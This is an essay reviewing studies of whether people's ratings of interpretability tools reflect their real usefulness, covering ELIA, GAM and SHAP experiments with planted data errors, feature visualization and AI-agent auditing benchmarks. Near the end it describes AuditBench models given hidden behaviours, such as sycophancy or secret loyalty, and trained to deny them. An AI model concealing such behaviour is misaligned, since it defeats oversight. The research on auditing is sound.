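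Cho and colleagues improved their website in a similar way. In an early trial, 145 people tried both the website and a blog post, and 74% preferred the website. But the ratings for "easy to use" and "easy to understand" left room for improvement, and some people wanted more help at the start, so the researchers added a guide that explains the model one step at a time. In the later experiment, people rated this guide as the most helpful feature, and complaints about not knowing where to look had almost disappeared. Nobody compared quiz scores with and without the guide, so its effect on learning is unknown.

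An earlier PatchLens workshop shows why designers shouldn't treat every low rating as a fault to repair. Thirteen philosophy students tried the logit lens in a programming notebook, and some of them, who had been the most confident at the start, came away less confident that they could explain how language models produce text. One reported being "now more aware of how confused I am". Lincroft and colleagues think these students had corrected an inflated view of their own knowledge, because they were making competent observations at the same time.

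### A quiz that nearly everyone passes

In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) tested a website with three pages that analyse a prompt in different ways. The attribution page shows a heatmap of how much each input token influenced each output token. The function vector page places the prompt in a three-dimensional plot among different kinds of task, such as translating a word or naming a capital. The circuit page graphs how information passes through features in the model's layers. On every page, a second AI model explains the chart in plain language.

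Eighteen computer science undergraduates used all three pages, rated them and answered three multiple-choice questions about each. Students with little experience of language models got 95% of the questions right, those with some experience got 98%, and the most experienced got 100%.

These scores show a ceiling effect, which occurs when a test is so easy that nearly everyone gets close to full marks. The novices averaged 95% on nine questions, so they got fewer than half a question wrong on average. Even if one page had taught its technique far better than another, the scores could hardly have differed. The PatchLens quiz did not have this problem, since people got 57% of the questions right with one tool and 67% with the other.

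Eidt and Feldhus found no significant correlation between experience and quiz score (0.30, p = 0.23) and conclude that ELIA helped to close the gap between novices and experts. But an easy quiz would hide such a gap whatever tool people used. With 18 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7.

The study also had no comparison group, so the students might have answered just as well from a textbook page or common sense. They often relied on the person running the session for context, and that person may have contributed more than the website to some of their correct answers. Researchers could avoid the ceiling effect by first trying the questions on people who haven't used the tool and replacing any that most of them answer correctly.

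Students rated the function vector and circuit pages higher than the attribution page (p = 0.006). The p-value is approximate because the test treats the ratings of the three pages as if they came from different people. The median rating was 5 out of 5 for the clarity of the three-dimensional plot, but only 3 for the heatmap's ease of use.

Eidt and Feldhus interpret these results as a clear preference for interactive displays over static ones, but they didn't test a static version of any page. The three pages they compared differ in technique, type of chart and amount of detail. They also describe the heatmap, which they treat as static here, as interactive elsewhere in the paper. Students may have disliked it because a large table of numbers for pairs of tokens is hard to read, whether or not it is interactive. To test the claim, researchers would have to give one group the working heatmap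 and another group a static image of it.

The claim that the written explanations helped novices has the same weakness, since every student saw them. Eidt and Feldhus did check the explanations for accuracy by comparing their statements with the data behind the charts. Based on their combined counts, 89% of the statements passed on the attribution page, 97% on the function vector page and 96% on the circuit page.

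The page that students liked least also had the least accurate explanations. If this happened regularly, it would be a good reason to trust ratings. With only three pages, though, it would happen by chance one time in three. The students also complained about the heatmap itself, not about errors in the text. In addition, the AI model that wrote the explanations helped check them.

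## Whether experts' ratings are better evidence

Students and online workers gave most of the ratings described so far. But tools for model internals are meant mostly for researchers, and Lincroft and colleagues note that almost all the evidence on how people read interpretability output comes from other kinds of tools. If experts judge tools better than lay users do, engineers could rely on their own ratings more than those studies suggest.

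According to Shymanski and colleagues, a 2022 review of explanation methods by Lopes and colleagues found that much of the literature measures user satisfaction with questionnaires and interviews. The reviewers considered this more useful with experts, who know more about the subject and the system, than with lay people, whose satisfaction may not reflect the quality of an explanation. Shymanski and colleagues mention no experiment that compared the two groups, so the claim is best treated as a hypothesis.

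Experts' ratings are plausibly better evidence than novices' ratings. Lincroft and colleagues cite research in which heatmaps of important pixels often looked similar whether or not the model had learned anything. A neat heatmap might impress a novice but not an engineer who knows this.

But experts in a subject can lack knowledge of the system they are rating. The three fraud analysts in the study by Amarasinghe and colleagues were good judges of suspicious orders, yet they felt surer of their decisions with LIME even though it didn't reduce losses. Knowing the subject may even mislead people, if Schuff and colleagues are right that participants mistook their own judgement of restaurant reviews for knowledge of the classifier. The case for giving experts' ratings more weight is stronger when the experts know how models and explanation methods work.

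Even experts don't know in advance what is wrong with the model they are examining, because an engineer who knew wouldn't need the tool.

### Data scientists and planted errors

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested people with this kind of expertise. They interviewed six data scientists about problems that come up in their work, then built the same problems into 1994 US census data and trained models on it to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Eleven other people who worked with machine learning at a large technology company used an interpretability tool to explore the data and a model.

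Six of them used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate contribution from each input:

score = f₁(age) + f₂(education) + f₃(hours worked) + …

Each contribution depends on only one input, so the tool can draw it as a curve, and the curves show the model's actual calculation. The other five used SHAP, the method from the loan study by Chromik and colleagues, to explain a model too complicated to draw this way. Both tools ranked the inputs by importance, showed how the prediction varied with a single input, and broke down individual predictions.

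Participants then answered ten questions, six of which each concerned one of the problems.

| Problem | How it appeared in the study | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values filled in badly | The researchers changed the age of 10% of high earners to 38, the average, so predicted income jumped at 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were separate kinds of employer | 1 of 11 |
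| Redundant inputs | Two inputs both recorded education, which split its importance between them | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Working hours came in four broad bands, such as 30 to 60 a week | 3 of 11 |
| Outdated data | Participants had to say whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases for debugging | Participants had to suggest improvements from explanations of 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

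People hardly needed a tool to notice the last two problems. Anyone who knows the data come from 1994 can doubt that the model still works. The other four problems were in the data the charts displayed, and participants noticed them 11 times out of a possible 44. The scoring was also generous. Kaur and colleagues asked questions that already pointed to the right input, and they gave credit for any answer that showed confusion or suspicion, or a wish for more tests.

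Participants were still confident. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 on average and the reasonableness of the explanations at 5.0. Some saw evidence of an error and rationalized it. One GAM user remarked that age 38 had the strongest positive effect on income and added, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Others trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available. Average trust in the tool was 3.70 before people answered the questions and 3.90 afterwards, so trust did not noticeably fall even though they missed most of the errors.

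The least satisfied participants had better reasons for their opinions. One SHAP user complained that different charts used different scales, found the importance scores misleading, and ended up doubting that SHAP was an interpretability tool at all. Many others hadn't noticed the different scales and misjudged how much each input contributed. A team could learn more from this user's complaint than from the average rating.

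The study had no group without a tool, so it can't show whether the tools helped people find more errors than they would have found by looking at the data. Participants were experts in machine learning but only moderately familiar with their tool, GAMs or SHAP (4 out of 7 on average), and someone who had used SHAP for years might have been harder to mislead. Trust and confidence also aren't the same as satisfaction, though a person who trusts a tool and feels sure she understands it will probably rate it well.

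### Scrambled explanations

Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 people with machine learning experience, who saw charts from one of the two tools. For about half of them, the researchers had scrambled the input names in the charts of importance and of individual predictions, so that the least important inputs appeared as the most important and vice versa. This is similar to giving colleagues a shuffled activation grid without telling them.

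| Measure | GAM compared with SHAP | Scrambled names compared with real ones |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in reading the charts | Higher | No significant difference |
| Confidence in understanding the charts | Higher | No significant difference |
| Mental demand and effort | Lower | No significant difference |
| Confidence that the explanations were reasonable | No significant difference | No significant difference |
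| Confidence that the model was reasonable | Lower, but only with scrambled names | Lower |
| Readiness to deploy the model | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The comparison between GAM and SHAP supports using experts' ratings. People found the GAM charts easier, felt they understood them better, and also read them more accurately. Across all participants, confidence in understanding correlated with accuracy at 0.49, so the two shared about 24% of their variance. Few studies with lay users found a closer match.

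Accuracy here only meant reading the charts correctly, such as naming the third most important input. Kaur and colleagues also asked what the score on each chart's axis represented. Between 2% and 6% of participants described it accurately, depending on the chart, and about half showed no understanding of it. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions. A data scientist could therefore answer the multiple-choice questions correctly, and be rightly confident in those answers, without knowing what the chart meant.

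The scrambled names are a better test of whether experts' ratings depend on content, and the result is much less favourable, since people found nonsensical explanations about as reasonable as real ones. With about 100 people in each group, the survey would probably have detected a drop of 0.4 standard deviations but could easily have missed a smaller one.

They did notice that something was wrong but blamed the model. This was reasonable, since nobody had told them that the names might be wrong, and a model that really relied on trivial inputs would deserve suspicion. But their mistake shows that experts, like the law students who read about the bail model, can't tell from an explanation alone whether it is true.

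Even this suspicion had little practical effect. About two thirds of participants leaned towards deploying the model, although nearly half of all participants had seen scrambled names. Some made up explanations to fit the charts. One person who saw scrambled SHAP charts said they made "actual sense" because a white, married, college-educated person with a full-time job would have a high income.

### Strict raters and discerning raters

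More experienced data scientists read the charts more accurately, were less willing to deploy the model, and rated the explanations as slightly less reasonable. Kaur and colleagues call these relations strong, but the correlation between experience and the rating of the explanations was only −0.17, which explains about 3% of the variance. The correlation with the rating of the model was −0.27, which explains about 7%.

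Lower ratings from experts don't show that their ratings are more informative. What matters is how far a rating falls when a tool gets worse:

discernment = average rating of the sound tool − average rating of the faulty one

Suppose novices rate real explanations 5.5 and scrambled ones 5.3, while experts rate them 4.5 and 4.3. The experts are a full point stricter, but both groups rate real explanations only 0.2 points higher than scrambled ones. A team that asked experts would therefore get lower ratings but no better guidance. If the experts had rated real explanations 5.5 and scrambled ones 3.5, their ratings would be far more useful.

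Kaur and colleagues had the data to test whether more experienced people were better at telling sound explanations from nonsensical ones, but their analysis of experience doesn't separate people who saw real names from those who saw scrambled ones. They report that the tendency to favour deployment, even with nonsensical explanations, was weaker among more experienced people. That could be because these people were better at spotting bad explanations or just because they were more cautious in general.

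Individuals with more experience were not always better at spotting problems either. One person with two months' experience of machine learning worried about the jump in income at around age 38, while another with four years' experience saw scrambled charts and reported no problems. Kaur and colleagues think that understanding accurately what the tool does matters more than years of practice, and that some experienced people relied on intuition and looked at the charts only superficially.

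### Predicting what a unit responds to

GAMs and SHAP explain how inputs affect a prediction. Two related experiments were instead about units inside a neural network that classifies photographs. Researchers often describe such a unit by making synthetic images. They start with random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to make the unit respond more strongly, until shapes such as eyes or stripes appear. A much simpler method is to search a large collection of photographs for the ones the unit responds to most.

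Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) compared experts with non-experts in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw images that produced very strong and very weak responses in a unit of a convolutional neural network (CNN), a common type of network for images. They then chose which of two new photographs would also produce a strong response. Ten experts took part in the first experiment. The second had 23 participants, ten of them experts, meaning people who were at least familiar with CNNs.

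Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) set a harder task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They covered part of a photograph with a plain square in one of two places, and participants chose the version the unit would respond to more strongly. To choose well, they had to know which part of the picture caused the response. Guessing would give 50% accuracy in every experiment.

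| Experiment | No example images | Synthetic images | Natural photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between photographs, 10 experts | Close to 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Choosing between photographs, 10 experts and 13 lay people | Not tested | 72% | 91% |
| Choosing between covered versions, online workers | 60% | 67% | About 67% |

The results weaken the case for relying on expert opinion, because synthetic images were popular with researchers. Many believed that these images isolate what makes a unit respond, while photographs contain misleading coincidences, such as dogs' eyes nearly always appearing with dogs' faces. Borowski and colleagues had included photographs only as a baseline and were surprised when they did better than the synthetic images. In the second study, which tested the supposed advantage directly, synthetic images did no better than photographs. Simply picking the version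 whose square hid the less varied part of the picture would have been right 63% of the time, so neither kind of image helped much.

Nobody had surveyed researchers before these experiments, so their enthusiasm for synthetic images wasn't a satisfaction rating. The images may be useful for other purposes. But specialists' high opinion of the method did not show that it was better than a much simpler alternative at the job they valued it for.

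The opinions people formed during the first experiment were more accurate. Participants performed better with photographs, and they were also more confident and answered about 3.7 seconds faster with them. However, they learned after every answer whether it was right, and people seem to judge tools better with such feedback. Borowski and colleagues also compared confidence and speed only for correct answers, so the results don't show whether people were less confident when they were wrong.

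The same participants rated how intuitive they found synthetic images for three units, which the researchers had chosen because they were easy to interpret. The average rating was neutral, individual ratings varied widely, and a few people found the images exhausting. Participants didn't rate photographs this way, so we can't say which method they would have preferred. But the neutral average doesn't reflect the fact that synthetic images raised accuracy from about 50% to 82%.

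### Experts compared with lay people

Borowski and colleagues expected the experts in their second experiment to do better than the lay participants, but found no significant difference (p = 0.44). There was no clear trend among the experts either. With synthetic images, those who knew the technique best did worse in the first experiment and better in the second. Some of the groups being compared contained only one person.

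The only experts in the later study were two of the researchers, Zimmermann and Borowski, who were 1 to 6 percentage points more accurate than the online workers. Even this small advantage is hard to attribute to their knowledge of neural networks, since they had designed the task and saw the same pictures several times.

Equal accuracy weakens the main reason for preferring experts' ratings, which is that experts know what a good answer looks like. Someone who understands how image networks work in general still doesn't know what a particular unit responds to until she sees the examples, and then she has to look for a common pattern like everyone else. But equal accuracy doesn't prove that experts and lay people would rate tools equally well, and groups of ten and thirteen are too small to rule out a moderate difference.

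Borowski and colleagues suggest that future studies may not need selected experts and could recruit larger groups of lay people. That makes sense for matching pictures, but it is less convincing for activation patching, where a user can't say whether a result helped her unless she knows what the experiment does and doesn't establish.

### Models with planted behaviours

Researchers need a realistic task with a known answer to test whether experts' ratings identify the better tool, and models with planted behaviours provide one. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such language models for *AuditBench*, a benchmark for methods of finding hidden behaviour. Each model has one of 14 behaviours, such as deferring too readily to users or being secretly loyal to a country, and doesn't admit to it when asked.

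An AI agent investigates each model with whichever tools the researchers give it. The most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations, and models that had been better trained not to confess were harder to audit. Even an expert who tried a tool only on the easier models could therefore overrate it.

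A second benchmark, *Would this change your answer?* (2026), gives a more direct warning about this. AI predictors judged whether a particular feature caused a language model's behaviour, and the researchers checked the answers by changing that feature. Some predictors had only the model's transcript, and others also had the output of one of three tools that read its activations. None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two models in the main test. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5, an AI model from Anthropic, spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

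Yet similar tools had clearly helped in earlier tests on models trained to show one narrow behaviour. If such planted behaviours are easier to find with these tools than behaviours that arise in ordinary training, researchers who learn a tool on planted examples may expect too much of it elsewhere. Their opinion could accurately reflect their experience and still mislead a team investigating a different kind of model.

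The tools' outputs may also look more helpful than they are. They nearly always described both the suspected cause and the behaviour, and they changed the predictors' answers, but they rarely said that one caused the other. An AI judge found that one tool's output explicitly stated this link for only 0.6% of the claims in which the feature did affect the behaviour. An engineer who asked about that behaviour might well find the output relevant and rate it highly, although no people rated the outputs in this test.

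Both benchmarks use AI systems in place of human investigators, so neither can show whether researchers prefer the tools that help them most. An AI agent's success is a poor substitute for a researcher's, because an agent can read thousands of lines of output without getting bored and may gain nothing from a chart that a person would understand at a glance. A direct test would have researchers look for planted behaviours with several tools and rate each one, but no such test seems to exist.

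Researchers could now test whether experts' ratings are more accurate than other people's, since Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models. Experts would diagnose some of the models with each tool, then rate the tool before learning whether their diagnoses were right. People with less experience would have to do the same, so that the accuracy of the two groups' ratings could be compared. Ideally, the study would leave out the people who built the tools, though this may be difficult in a small field.
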